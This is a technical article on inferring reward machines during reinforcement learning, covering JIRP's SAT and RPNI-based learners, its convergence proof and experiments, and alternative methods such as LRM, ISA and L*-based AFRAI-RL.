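Some ambiguity about the machine remains however long the agent explores. No cell in the corridor is both coffee machine and office, so no episode can test what the machine does on the label {coffee, office}. The true machine has three states, and in each of them this label could lead to any of the three states with a reward of 0 or 1, so 6³ = 216 machines of the smallest size agree on every episode that can occur. Xu and colleagues assume a unique true machine to simplify their exposition, but they note that several machines can encode the same reward function and that JIRP works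 in that case too. In a typical run of their driving task, JIRP learned a machine that differed from the one they had written but was equivalent to it on all attainable label sequences.

### How the formula grows

With m labels, R different rewards and n prefixes, φ_k has k²m + kmR + kn variables. Most of its clauses usually belong to group 4, which contains k² clauses for every non-empty prefix.

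| Sample | k | Labels | Prefixes | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two corridor traces | 1 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| The two corridor traces | 2 | 3 | 6 | 36 | 56 |
| All five corridor traces | 3 | 3 | 15 | 90 | 225 |
| 20 office episodes of 1,000 steps | 5 | 9 | up to 20,001 | up to 100,320 | up to 600,590 |

The last row is a hypothetical sample for the task of delivering both coffee and mail, with one label for each of the eight events and the empty label. Traces that begin alike share prefixes, which reduces the numbers. Long episodes affect the numbers more than labels do. Eight events allow 2⁸ = 256 possible labels, and each further event doubles that number. But a label that never occurs in the sample adds no constraints, so the learner can leave it out of the formula and fill in its transitions afterwards.

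*Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) gives the same order of growth, the number of prefixes times the square of the number of states, for an earlier encoding by Heule and Verwer. That encoding is for deterministic finite automata (DFAs), which accept or reject a sequence instead of giving a reward at each step.

The number of candidate machines grows much faster than the formula and is a bigger obstacle. With three labels and two rewards, there are 8 machines with one state, 4,096 with two, about 10 million with three and about 69 billion with four. A solver does not go through them one at a time, because each value it fixes can determine many others, as in the example with k = 2. But to reject a size, it has to rule out every machine of that size, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

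Part of that work is redundant because renaming the states other than the initial one gives (k − 1)! copies of the same machine, or 120 for k = 6, and the solver may have to refute each of them. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* and *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) add clauses that fix the order in which the states are numbered, so the solver can skip the copies.

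The search over k may also never end. If two episodes have the same labels but different rewards, no machine of any size fits both, and the learner would keep increasing k. This problem arises in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) because the agent can misperceive events. The paper suggests capping the number of states and falling back on the last valid machine.

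SAT solving is still used to learn reward machines. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) uses a formula that also covers the labelling function, which is unknown in its setting. But Xu and colleagues judged that SAT solving does not scale to large problems, and for those they used a faster method that does not guarantee a smallest machine.

### Merging states instead of searching

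The RPNI-RM method adapts Regular Positive Negative Inference (RPNI), an algorithm that Oncina and García published in 1992. It starts from a machine that stores the whole sample, then makes that machine smaller step by step.

The memorising machine is a prefix tree. It has one node for each prefix, and each edge carries a label and the reward the agent received at that step. The two corridor traces give a tree with six nodes: ε, "-", "o", "-, c", "-, c, -" and "-, c, -, o". The tree reproduces both traces but has no transitions for any other sequence.

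RPNI-RM then tries to merge nodes. *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) describes the usual procedure, which goes through the nodes in a fixed order and tries to merge each with an earlier one. A merged node may have two transitions with the same label that lead to different nodes. The algorithm then merges those nodes too, and repeats this until the machine is deterministic again. If these merges give one transition two different rewards, the machine contradicts the sample, and the algorithm undoes the whole attempt. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses two colours to track this process for Mealy machines, red for states that will be in the final machine and blue for nodes that may still be merged into others.

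For the two traces, with shorter prefixes first, there are six attempts:

| Attempted merge | Further merge needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "-" with ε | none | kept |
| "o" with ε | none | kept |
| "-, c" with ε | "-, c, -" with ε | undone: the office would give both 0 and 1 |
| "-, c, -" with ε | none | undone for the same reason |
| "-, c, -" with "-, c" | none | kept |
| "-, c, -, o" with ε | none | kept |

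Two states remain. In the initial state, waiting and visiting the office change nothing, and getting coffee leads to the other state. There, waiting changes nothing, and visiting the office gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the initial state. This is the coffee machine that rewards one delivery for each coffee. In the run by hand, the learner reached it only after ruling out two other two-state machines, including one in which waiting worked as well as getting coffee.

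RPNI-RM did better here because of its merge order. It first treats a step as changing nothing, and adds a state only when the sample rules that out. This suits tasks in which most steps have the empty label and do not affect the reward. When the passage of time does matter, the same merge order can produce a wrong machine until the sample includes a trace that shows the difference.

One transition is still missing because the agent never returns to the coffee machine in either trace while it already has coffee. RPNI-RM sends every missing transition to an extra sink state, which the machine never leaves and where the output is fixed but arbitrary. This gives the machine three states, one more than the smallest consistent machine. A SAT solver also has to fill in the missing transition without evidence from the traces, but it uses one of the two existing states.

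Suppose the output in the sink is always 0. If the agent waits at the coffee machine for one step, the hypothesis machine enters the sink and predicts no further reward, even though the agent has coffee and can still deliver it. If the agent then delivers the coffee, it produces the counterexample (c, c, -, o; 0, 0, 0, 1). Once this trace is in the sample, RPNI-RM merges the second visit with the first, and the sink becomes unreachable for these three labels. If the output were always 1 instead, the agent would learn to wait at the coffee machine for a reward that does not exist, and its first attempt would reveal the error.

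### What the faster method gives up

RPNI-RM runs in polynomial time. The tree has at most one node per recorded step, plus the root. A tree with n nodes has at most n(n − 1)/2 pairs to try merging, and checking each pair takes polynomial time. The result always fits the sample because the algorithm starts from a consistent machine and keeps only consistent merges.

But RPNI-RM never undoes a merge it has kept, and an early merge can rule out later ones. In the rooms and buttons example, suppose there are four rooms, p, q, r and s, with one button shared by p and r, another by r and s, and a third by s and q. Two states are enough, one for p and s and one for q and r. RPNI-RM takes the rooms in alphabetical order. It merges p with the initial state, then q as well, since p and q share no button. Room r shares a button with p, so it needs a second state. Room s shares one button with q and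 another with r, so it needs a third. The sink is the fourth state.

*An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* reports that RPNI often produces small automata in practice. RPNI is guaranteed to find the smallest one only if the sample is informative enough. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which adapts RPNI to a related kind of machine, proves that its algorithm returns a minimal result if the sample meets a condition called structure completeness. JIRP cannot ensure such a condition, because it stores only counterexamples and the label sequences needed to block a bad merge may be impossible in the environment.

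With RPNI-RM, the hypothesis machine can therefore have more states than the true one, so the argument that JIRP must eventually stop changing its machine no longer applies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantee fails for this variant, but report that the policies usually still converge to optimal ones. In all their experiments, they inferred the machines with an existing implementation of RPNI rather than a SAT solver.

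## What is proved about JIRP and what its experiments measured

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity. The theorem assumes that every inferred machine is minimal and that episodes are long enough. In outline, the agent eventually tries everything it can do, so the learner cannot keep a wrong machine forever. Once the machine stops changing, QRM finds the optimal policy for it.

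### Every possible trajectory eventually occurs

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. It is attainable if every transition in it has positive probability, and m-attainable if it also has at most m steps. According to Lemma 1 of the preprint, the agent almost surely follows every m-attainable trajectory at least once if the step limit is at least m.

The reason is that the agent picks a random action with probability ε. If it has four moves and ε is 0.1, each move has a probability of at least 0.025 at every step, whatever the q-functions contain. On a grid where moves never fail, the four-step coffee route therefore has a probability of at least 0.025⁴, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷, in every episode. The probability that the agent has still not taken this route after n episodes is at most (1 − 4 × 10⁻⁷)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. The same reasoning applies to any other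 attainable trajectory, with a different lower bound on its probability.

This argument holds only if ε stays fixed or does not shrink too fast. Experimenters often lower ε during training, and if it falls quickly enough, the agent has a positive probability of never trying some trajectories.

The lemma also gives no useful estimate of how long exploration takes. For one particular sequence of 20 moves, the guaranteed probability per episode is only about 9 × 10⁻³³. In practice the agent does not need one particular trajectory, because the machine reads only labels and many trajectories have the same labels. The rest of the proof uses the corollary that the agent almost surely produces every attainable label sequence of up to m steps.

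### Why the learner stops changing its machine

Each counterexample permanently rules out the current machine, and a minimal machine never has more states than the true machine A. The number of states also never falls, because a smaller machine that fitted the enlarged sample would also have fitted the old one, and the learner would have chosen it then. In the corridor run, the machines had 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and finally 3 states. Xu and colleagues conclude that the learner must eventually stop, because only finitely many machines have no more states than A.

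As written, that last step has a gap, because it requires a finite set of possible reward values. The definition of a reward machine allows any real number as an output, so there are infinitely many machines even with a single state. For example, one could output 0.5 for coffee and another 0.51.

That condition is easy to meet. The true machine has one output for each pair of machine state and label, so the environment can give at most |A| · 2^|P| different rewards, where |P| is the number of events. If a solver chooses outputs only from the rewards in the sample, as in the formula that Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues wrote out, it has finitely many machines to choose from. The corridor has about 10 million such machines with up to three states. The learner could in principle try very many of them, but it needed five inferences in the run worked by hand.

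### How long an episode must be

It remains to show that the final machine, H, is correct on every attainable label sequence. Suppose H outputs a wrong reward on one of them. If that sequence fits into an episode, the agent eventually produces it and the learner replaces H, which contradicts H being the final machine. H can therefore be wrong only on sequences longer than an episode, so Xu and colleagues need a bound on the length of the shortest sequence on which H is wrong.

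They get it by translating everything into finite automata that accept or reject sequences:

1. The automaton for a reward machine reads pairs of a label and a reward, and accepts a sequence of pairs if the machine would output exactly those rewards. It has one state more than the machine, which it enters at the first wrong reward and never leaves.
2. The automaton for the environment accepts exactly the attainable label sequences. After a few labels the agent might be in any of several cells, so the automaton has to keep track of the whole set of cells where it could be. An environment with |M| states has 2^|M| such sets.
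3. Combining the two gives an automaton with 2^|M| · (|A| + 1) states for the true machine, and one with at most as many for H.
4. By a textbook theorem, if two automata with n₁ and n₂ states do not accept the same sequences, they already disagree on some sequence of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols.

The required episode length is therefore

2^|M| · (|A| + 1) + 2^|M| · (|A| + 1) − 1 = 2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1.

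With the 108 cells of the office grid and the three machine states of the coffee task, this comes to 2¹¹¹ − 1 steps, or about 2.6 × 10³³. At a billion simulated steps per second, one episode would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ years. Episodes in the experiment had 1,000 steps.

The formula gives a length that is sufficient in the worst case but far longer than necessary. Most of the excess comes from the sets of cells, which are only needed because the proof works with label sequences instead of trajectories. One can argue more directly by tracking the agent's cell, the state of H and the state of A at each step. There are at most |M| · |A|² combinations of these. If a combination occurred twice on the shortest trajectory where H and A end up giving different rewards, cutting out the steps between the two occurrences would leave a shorter trajectory that is still possible and ends in the same disagreement.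 The shortest trajectory therefore never repeats a combination, so it has at most |M| · |A|² steps.

| Task | Environment states | Machine states | Length in the theorem | \|M\| · \|A\|² | Episode length used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 3 | 63 | 27 | – |
| Office: deliver coffee | 108 | 3 | 2.6 × 10³³ | 972 | 1,000 |
| Office: coffee to the office, then coffee to the front desk | 108 | 5 | 3.9 × 10³³ | 2,700 | 1,000 |
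| Minecraft world: make a stick | 441 | 3 | 4.5 × 10¹³³ | 3,969 | 400 |

By this count, the 1,000-step episodes were long enough for the coffee task. For the other two experimental tasks in the table, they were shorter than even the smaller bound, but they may still have been long enough, because that bound is a worst case. In the corridor, for example, the bound is 27 steps, but the longest counterexample had seven.

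### From the correct machine to the optimal policy

After the last change of machine, H gives the right reward on every attainable label sequence, so any policy earns the same reward in the product of the environment and H as in the real task. QRM's updates are ordinary q-learning updates on this product. The agent tries every action in every reachable cell infinitely often, and each time QRM updates the q-functions of all machine states. Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof therefore applies, provided the learning rates shrink as the proof requires. This convergence result is Theorem 1 of the preprint.

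H may still be wrong on label sequences that cannot occur. QRM may then keep computing wrong values for pairs of cell and machine state that the agent cannot reach, such as being at the coffee machine while the reward machine is in a state that no route there produces. These errors do not harm the policy, because the target for a pair the agent can reach depends only on pairs it can reach from there.

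Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to the version with batches and copied q-functions. Copying changes only the starting values after an inference, which do not matter in the limit. Batching delays the inference, but every trace in a batch contradicts the current machine, so each inference still rules that machine out permanently.

The guarantee does not extend to RPNI-RM, because both the required episode length and the limit on the number of machines depend on H being no larger than A. With RPNI-RM, only the step limit limits the number of counterexamples. Each label sequence can contradict a machine at most once, but with three labels there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, sequences of 1,000 steps. Xu and colleagues used RPNI in all the preprint's experiments, so their theorems and measurements concern different variants of JIRP.

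### The experiments in the preprint

The preprint tests JIRP, with batching, copied q-functions and RPNI-RM all in use, on nine tasks in three simulated worlds.

In the driving task, a car has to get from A to B on a small map. The horizontal roads are priority roads and the vertical ones are ordinary roads. The car can go straight, turn left, turn right or stay in place, and it makes a U-turn at the end of a road. The three events are stopping at an intersection, coming out of an intersection onto a priority road, and being at B. The car earns a reward of 1 if it reaches B without breaking the right-of-way rules, and 0 otherwise.

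The office world has four tasks:

- fetch coffee and take it to the office;
- fetch mail and take it to the office;
- go to the office, then to the coffee machine, back to the office, and finally to the mail;
- take coffee to the office, then fetch coffee again and take it to the front desk.

The Minecraft world is named after a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them. It is a grid of 21 by 21 cells, also with four tasks:

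- make a plank, by getting wood and then using a toolshed;
- make a stick, by getting wood and then using a workbench;
- make a bow, by visiting the workbench, getting wood, returning to the workbench and using a factory;
- make a bridge, by getting wood, iron and wood again, and then using the factory.

In both grids the agent moves north, south, east or west and, unlike the car, may slip sideways. It makes the intended move with probability 0.9 and slips into the adjacent cell on each side with probability 0.05.

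Xu and colleagues compared JIRP with two baselines. The first, QAS, is q-learning in an augmented state space, where the agent's state also records whether it has encountered each event so far. The second, HRL, is a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning in which a meta-controller picks an event to bring about next, and a neural network trained for that event picks the individual moves. They ran each method ten times and plotted the reward during training. For the grid worlds, they averaged the reward over the four tasks.

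| | Driving | Office world | Minecraft world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 100 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Episodes between inferences | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| JIRP reached optimal policies within | 100,000 steps | 150,000 steps | 400,000 steps |
| QAS and HRL | near-zero reward for up to 2 million steps | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

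(The introduction of the preprint gives 60% for the Minecraft world too. The 50% comes from the section that reports the experiment.)

JIRP needed few inferences to reach these results. If every episode ran to its step limit, the 100,000 steps of driving made up 1,000 episodes, with at most ten inferences. In the office world, 150,000 steps made up 150 episodes, with at most five inferences, and in the Minecraft world there were at most 33 inferences. The corridor run also took five inferences, for a smaller task, but each of its counterexamples stopped at the first wrong prediction. In a full office episode of 1,000 steps, the agent can pass the coffee machine, the mail and the office many times in different orders, so a single trace may rule out many wrong machines.

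JIRP found optimal policies even though RPNI-RM does not guarantee minimal machines and the episodes were dozens of orders of magnitude shorter than the theorem requires. Neither a guarantee of minimality nor episodes of the required length seems to be necessary on tasks of this size. However, nine tasks are a small sample, and each has a reward machine with only a few states.

### Why a record of past events is not enough

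QAS gives the agent some memory, which is enough for some of the tasks. For example, to deliver coffee, the agent only needs to know whether it has encountered the coffee machine, and its memory includes this information.

The record loses the order of events. An agent that went to the office and then fetched coffee has the same record as one that has already delivered its coffee, although the next visit to the office earns a reward of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The values for this record are therefore unreliable. But an agent that fetches coffee first never has this record before it delivers, so QAS can still represent the best policy.

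Repetition causes more serious trouble. In the last office task, the agent has to fetch coffee twice:

| Progress | Events on record | Next destination |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | coffee machine |
| First coffee fetched | coffee | office |
| First coffee delivered | coffee, office | coffee machine |
| Second coffee fetched | coffee, office | front desk |
| Second coffee delivered | coffee, office, front desk | none |

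The record is the same before and after the second coffee, but the destination changes. If the route from the office to the coffee machine and the route from the coffee machine to the front desk share a cell but leave it in different directions, no fixed move in that cell works for both. A reward machine has a separate state for each stage, and so a separate q-function for each.

Two of the four tasks in each grid world involve going back to a place. If all four tasks give equal reward, an agent that solved the other two perfectly and never completed the two that involve going back would average 50% of the optimal reward. The baselines' results of 60% and 50% fit that pattern, though other combinations of results on the four tasks could give the same averages.

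In the driving task, the car must stay for exactly one step at every ordinary intersection and then go. At the first one, the car can tell from the record whether it has stopped, because the entry for stopping changes from no to yes when it stays. The entry then remains yes, so at the second ordinary intersection the car is in the same cell with the same record before and after its stop. A policy that always takes the same action there either never stops or never leaves. A car that chose at random, staying with probability x, would stay for exactly one step with probability x(1 − x), which is at most one quarter. The record also does not show whether the car has already broken a rule.

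This probably explains why the baselines in the driving experiment stayed near zero. Two million steps are 20,000 episodes, 20 times as many as JIRP needed. QAS therefore had far more opportunities than JIRP to come across a first reward, so finding one was probably not the only difficulty.

HRL has a different limitation, which is that training a network only to reach B does not teach it to stop on the way. The task cannot be expressed as a plain list of events to bring about, because the car must also avoid stopping at the wrong intersections. Toro Icarte and colleagues warned in their 2018 paper that hierarchical methods might settle on suboptimal policies even with unlimited training, whereas QRM does not.

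The comparison shows that learning a machine works much better than using a memory that cannot hold the necessary information. It doesn't measure how many extra steps JIRP takes because it has to learn the machine. Measuring that would require running QRM with the true machine on the same tasks, which is not one of the preprint's baselines. A q-learning agent with a suitable memory, such as the last few events in order, would also have been a stronger baseline than QAS. HRL used neural networks while JIRP used tables, so part of the difference between them may be because the networks train more slowly.

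### What changed in the conference version

The version published in June 2020 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) has the same title and authors as the preprint. In its abstract, Xu and colleagues state that JIRP almost surely converges to an optimal policy, but they omit the preprint abstract's two conditions, that the machines are minimal and the episodes are sufficiently long. In the slides for *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, a talk on the paper, co-author Daniel Neider (2023) lists a sufficient episode length and random exploration with probability ε as premises of the theorem. Elsewhere in the slides, he stresses that it is crucial to infer minimal machines.

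The experiments also changed. On their conference poster, Xu and colleagues report that JIRP significantly outperformed three baselines. The preprint used the same three worlds but only two baselines. The added one is probably DDQN, since Neider shows office-world results for JIRP, HRL and DDQN. DDQN usually stands for double deep q-network, a form of q-learning that replaces the table with neural networks and uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. According to Neider, only JIRP, of the three methods, converged to an optimal policy. The poster's example task, taking mail to the office and then going to the front desk, is not among the preprint's four office tasks. The preprint's step counts and percentages therefore can't be assumed to be results of the conference paper.

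The two accounts also differ in how the learner infers its machines. The preprint uses RPNI, while Neider presents the algorithm with a SAT solver that finds a minimal machine, which is the variant the theorem covers. He does not say which method produced the curves he shows.

The poster also claims that JIRP can improve sampling efficiency, the amount of experience an agent needs, "by at least 20 times". The preprint's driving figures would give this factor, since JIRP needed at most 100,000 steps and the baselines had learned almost nothing after 2 million. Its results in the other two worlds do not support such a large number, because the office comparison ends at 200,000 steps, 1.3 times what JIRP needed, and the Minecraft comparison ends at 600,000, or 1.5 times. The baselines were still short of the optimum at those points, so the true factors may be larger.

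## Other ways to learn the machine during training

JIRP infers its machine from rewards alone, and only from episodes whose rewards it failed to predict. But a machine may predict every reward correctly and still not store what the agent needs to remember, and JIRP has nothing to learn from until the agent receives a reward that the machine didn't predict. Four other methods, all first published in 2019 or 2020, use different evidence.

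### Machines that predict the next label

In the office grid, the agent always knows which cell it is in, but many tasks are only partially observable, meaning the agent can't see everything that affects what happens next. The main example in *Learning Reward Machines*, by Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, has three rooms joined by a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or blue room and removes any earlier cookie. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1.

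A single-state machine predicts every reward in this task, because it only has to output 1 when the label contains the event "cookie eaten". JIRP could therefore learn this machine and never find a counterexample. But the machine gives the agent no memory, and the right action in the hallway depends on whether the agent has pressed the button and which room it has already found empty.

The learned reward machine method (LRM) therefore looks for a machine that is perfect in the following sense. For every history h the agent can produce and every action a,

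Pr(o′, r | h, a) = Pr(o′, r | o, u, a),

where o is the latest observation in h, u is the machine state after h, and o′ and r are the observation and reward that follow the action. The current observation and machine state then predict as much as the whole history does. In the cookie task, a perfect machine needs four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue room. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for pairs of observation and machine state is then optimal for the task. They also prove that a perfect machine exists if the events are detailed enough and the agent can only ever hold finitely many different beliefs about the hidden state.

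Estimating all these probabilities would be expensive, especially if the observations are images. LRM only checks which labels can follow which. Let N(u, ℓ) be the set of labels that came next anywhere in the traces when the machine was in state u and the current label was ℓ. Among all machines with at most a fixed number of states, LRM looks for one that minimises

Σ_i Σ_t log |N(x_{i,t}, ℓ_{i,t})|,

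where i runs over the traces and t over their steps, and x_{i,t} and ℓ_{i,t} are the machine state and the label at that step. A machine scores well if few labels are possible next. With the one-state machine, five different labels can follow when the agent leaves the hallway: the orange room, and the green and blue rooms each with or without a cookie. Every departure costs log 5, or about 1.61. With the four-state machine in the state "cookie in the green room", only three labels can follow, because the green room must contain a cookie and the blue room can't. The cost falls to log 3, or about 1.10.

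With enough traces from a sufficiently random policy, every perfect machine within the size limit minimises this sum, but an imperfect machine can minimise it too. In the paper's counterexample, the agent is in a room where a hidden force usually drags it downwards when it tries to go up, and pressing a button turns the force off. Pressing the button changes how likely each move is to succeed but not which labels can follow, so remembering the press doesn't lower the sum that LRM minimises.

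LRM uses local search to find a good machine. It starts from a random machine, scores every machine that differs from it in one transition, and moves to the best of them. When none is better than the current machine, it starts again from another random one. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues compared this method with two exact solvers and with tabu search, which they used in their original 2019 paper. Tabu search keeps a list of recent machines that it may not revisit. Each method had ten minutes per problem.

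| Method | Best solution found, out of 120 problems (ties count for each) |
|---|---|
| Local search with restarts | 85 |
| Constraint programming (exact) | 60 |
| Mixed integer linear programming (exact) | 38 |
| Tabu search | 28 |

Constraint programming usually performed better when the traces totaled at most 10,000 steps, and local search performed better on larger problems. LRM also shortens the traces by dropping repeated labels. In the cookie task, this reduces a million steps to about 49,000 labels, but it also removes information about how long the agent stayed in each place.

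The agent first makes 200,000 random moves to collect traces for the first machine. After that, LRM searches again whenever it sees an unexpected label, meaning one not in N(u, ℓ), just as JIRP does when it sees an unexpected reward. The search does not use the machine's outputs, which LRM sets afterwards to the average reward observed for each machine state and label.

LRM also changes QRM, which normally updates the q-functions of all machine states after every step. A step that happened in one machine state may be impossible in another. For example, the agent cannot find a cookie in the green room when there is none. LRM therefore skips the update for machine states in which, according to N, the observed label could not have come next.

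The paper tests LRM in the cookie task and two others with the same layout of rooms. In the symbol task, a sign in the orange room tells the agent which symbol to visit, and sometimes in which room, and a wrong choice gives a reward of -1. In the two-keys task, the agent must open two doors to reach a cup of coffee, but it can carry only one key at a time and doesn't know where the keys are. LRM learned an optimal policy in the cookie task and came close to one in the symbol task. In the two-keys task, it did considerably better when combined with a neural version of QRM than with DDQN. The baselines were DDQN with the last ten observations as input, and three methods that use recurrent neural networks as memory (A3C, ACER and PPO). They all beat a random agent but made little progress, even though the graphs show their best runs and LRM's median run.

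### Automata from successes, failures and unfinished attempts

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, by Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, covers tasks that end in success or failure. Its method, ISA, sorts traces by how they end and does not model numerical rewards. A goal trace ends in success, a dead-end trace ends in failure (in the office, when the agent breaks a decoration), and an incomplete trace stops before the task has ended. The automaton has an accepting state and a rejecting state, and it never leaves either once it enters. It fits the sample of traces if all goal traces end in the accepting state, all dead-end traces in the rejecting state and all incomplete traces in neither.

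Each edge of the automaton has a formula over events, such as "coffee and not office". If a label satisfies none of the formulas on a state's outgoing edges, the automaton stays in that state. JIRP, by contrast, needs a separate entry for every label in every machine state.

ISA finds the automaton with ILASP, an inductive logic programming system. ILASP takes background knowledge, examples and a list of permitted rules, and returns a smallest set of permitted rules that explains the examples. For ISA, the background knowledge describes how any automaton moves through a trace, and each example is a trace written as facts about which event was true at which step. There are three kinds of permitted rule:

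- there is an edge from state u to state u′;
- this edge is blocked whenever event e is absent;
- this edge is blocked whenever event e is present.

An edge with the formula "coffee and not office" takes three rules: one for the edge, one that blocks it without coffee and one that blocks it at the office. Because each condition is a separate rule, formulas need no preset maximum length. The paper's automaton for delivering coffee without breaking a decoration has four states and five edges, which take 14 rules. These are chosen from 102 permitted rules, given the office grid's eight events and a limit of one edge from any state to another.

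The corridor example shows how much this way of writing automata helps. ISA also labels the starting cell, so a successful delivery gives the goal trace "-, c, -, o", where the first "-" is the start. Suppose that this is the first trace in the sample and that each wrong automaton then meets a trace that refutes it:

| Smallest automaton that fits | Rules | Incomplete trace that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
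| Any label completes the task | 1 | - |
| The office completes the task | 2 | -, o |
| Coffee completes the task | 2 | -, c |
| Any step after getting coffee completes the task | 3 | -, c, - |
| The office completes the task once the agent has had coffee | 4 | none |

After the third refutation, ISA has to add a state, because each of the three labels has occurred without completing the task. The last automaton is correct, and no other automaton with three states and at most four rules fits these traces. JIRP also made five inferences in the corridor, but several machines of the smallest size still fitted its sample. The results differ partly because the ISA episode ends with the delivery, so ISA has nothing to learn about what happens afterwards, and partly because ISA prefers few rules. For JIRP, an automaton in which waiting leads to the rewarding state is as small as any other, whereas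 ISA leaves the state unchanged by default and adds edges and conditions only when the traces require them.

By default, ILASP would also accept automata in which a label satisfies the formulas of two edges that lead to different states. The agent would then not know which stage of the task it had reached. ISA prevents this by requiring that, for any two edges that lead to different states, some event must be present for one and absent for the other.

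A second set of constraints breaks symmetries, as some SAT encodings do, so that ILASP does not examine copies of the same automaton with its states renamed. ISA also numbers the edges between each pair of states, which creates further copies. With two edges allowed per pair, each of the five edges in the coffee automaton can be number 1 or number 2, so the same automaton has 32 descriptions. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues fix the numbering by following the edges from the initial state in a set order and numbering each state when it is first reached. They prove that every automaton of this kind has exactly one such numbering.

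ISA guarantees that the learned automaton has the fewest states possible for the chosen maximum number of edges between two states. In grid worlds and in tasks with continuous states, agents that learned their automaton eventually earned about the same average reward as agents that were given a handwritten one at the start.

### Learning by asking questions

The methods described so far learn from whatever traces the agent happens to produce. L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, instead learns an unknown automaton using two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the automaton accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a sequence on which it is wrong. An agent running JIRP in effect answers only equivalence queries, by acting on its hypothesis machine until a reward contradicts it.

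Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted L* to reward machines. Their algorithm is called AFRAI-RL, and several of them also worked on JIRP. Its sequences consist of pairs of a label and a reward, and a membership query asks whether the environment gives these rewards for these labels. To find out whether waiting and getting coffee lead to the same machine state in the corridor, the learner can try the same continuation after each:

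- (-, 0), (-, 0), (o, 1): no, because the agent earns nothing at the office without coffee;
- (c, 0), (-, 0), (o, 1): yes.

The answers differ, so the two beginnings must lead to different machine states. In the run worked by hand, JIRP learned this only because the agent wasted a step pursuing a reward that did not exist.

L* records the answers in a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation. Beginnings with identical rows count as the same state. L* keeps asking queries until the table determines a complete automaton. For this, every one-step extension of a beginning that stands for a state must have the same row as some such beginning, and two beginnings with identical rows must still have identical rows after the same further step. With |Σ| symbols, n states and a longest counterexample of length c, L* needs on the order of |Σ|n² + n log c membership queries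 and at most n − 1 equivalence queries. In the corridor, three labels and two rewards make six symbols. The automaton has four states, one for each machine state and one for sequences with a wrong reward, so |Σ|n² is 96.

In reinforcement learning, nobody knows the answers beforehand, so the agent has to find them by acting. For each membership query, AFRAI-RL builds a temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent reaches the next label in the queried sequence. The agent uses a separate set of q-functions to learn to follow the sequence. If it produces the labels and gets the queried rewards, the answer is yes, and if it gets other rewards, the answer is no. If the query is still unsettled after 500 episodes, AFRAI-RL provisionally answers no and corrects the answer if the sequence turns up later. For equivalence queries, the agent runs QRM on the hypothesis machine,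 as in JIRP.

Some queries have no answer because the environment can't produce the sequence. In the corridor, the agent can't step from the coffee machine straight into the office, so it would answer no to every query that contains this step. L* would then learn an automaton that describes both what can happen in the corridor and what earns a reward. The agent can reach seven combinations of cell and machine state, so this automaton would have eight states instead of four.

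Gaon and Brafman (2019) ran into a similar difficulty in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*. They use L* to learn an automaton that accepts the histories ending in a particular reward. The automaton reads the environment's states and actions directly, so it needs no labelling function. They prove that learning converges to an optimal policy if some finite automaton can describe the rewards and the agent never stops trying every action. The proof relies on the agent eventually producing each history that L* queries, which it can't do if the history is impossible. In their implementation, the agent gives up after a fixed number of attempts and answers no.

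Gaon and Brafman compared L* with evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), an algorithm related to RPNI that prefers merges supported by more examples. They combined each with q-learning and with R-max, a method that learns a model of the environment. Their first test was a set of levers that give a reward only for certain sequences of pulls, such as lever 1 four times and then lever 3. The agent can try any sequence of pulls, and L* did much better than EDSM.

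In the second test, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid cleans up stains and collects fruit, and its moves go in the intended direction only 60% of the time. When the robot was rewarded for picking fruit after cleaning all the stains, EDSM with R-max learned a good policy within roughly 8 million steps, while L* with R-max made no significant progress. Gaon and Brafman explain that the robot could produce too few of the queried histories, so L* learned a large automaton that fitted only one map. When the robot was rewarded for picking fruit straight after two moves to the right, L* found an optimal policy after about 10 million steps, while EDSM got stuck on a worse one. Learning from queries seems to work best when the rule is short and the agent can easily produce the queried histories.

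*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) uses L* in a similar cycle. The agent learns a Mealy machine, uses it to collect rewards until an observation contradicts it, and then goes back to L*. According to *Learning Reward Machines*, this method must be given a model of the environment.

### AFRAI-RL against JIRP and LRM

Xu, Wu and colleagues ran AFRAI-RL, JIRP with a SAT solver, LRM with QRM, and PPO on five tasks, with ten runs each. In the office tasks, the agent has to visit marked places in a given order. To make a hammer or a spear in the Minecraft world, it has to collect four materials in order and take them to the workbench. The table gives the approximate number of steps before each method reached an optimal policy.

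| Task | Training steps allowed | AFRAI-RL | JIRP (SAT) | LRM and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office: a, b, a, c | 1 million | 0.2 million | not reached | not reached |
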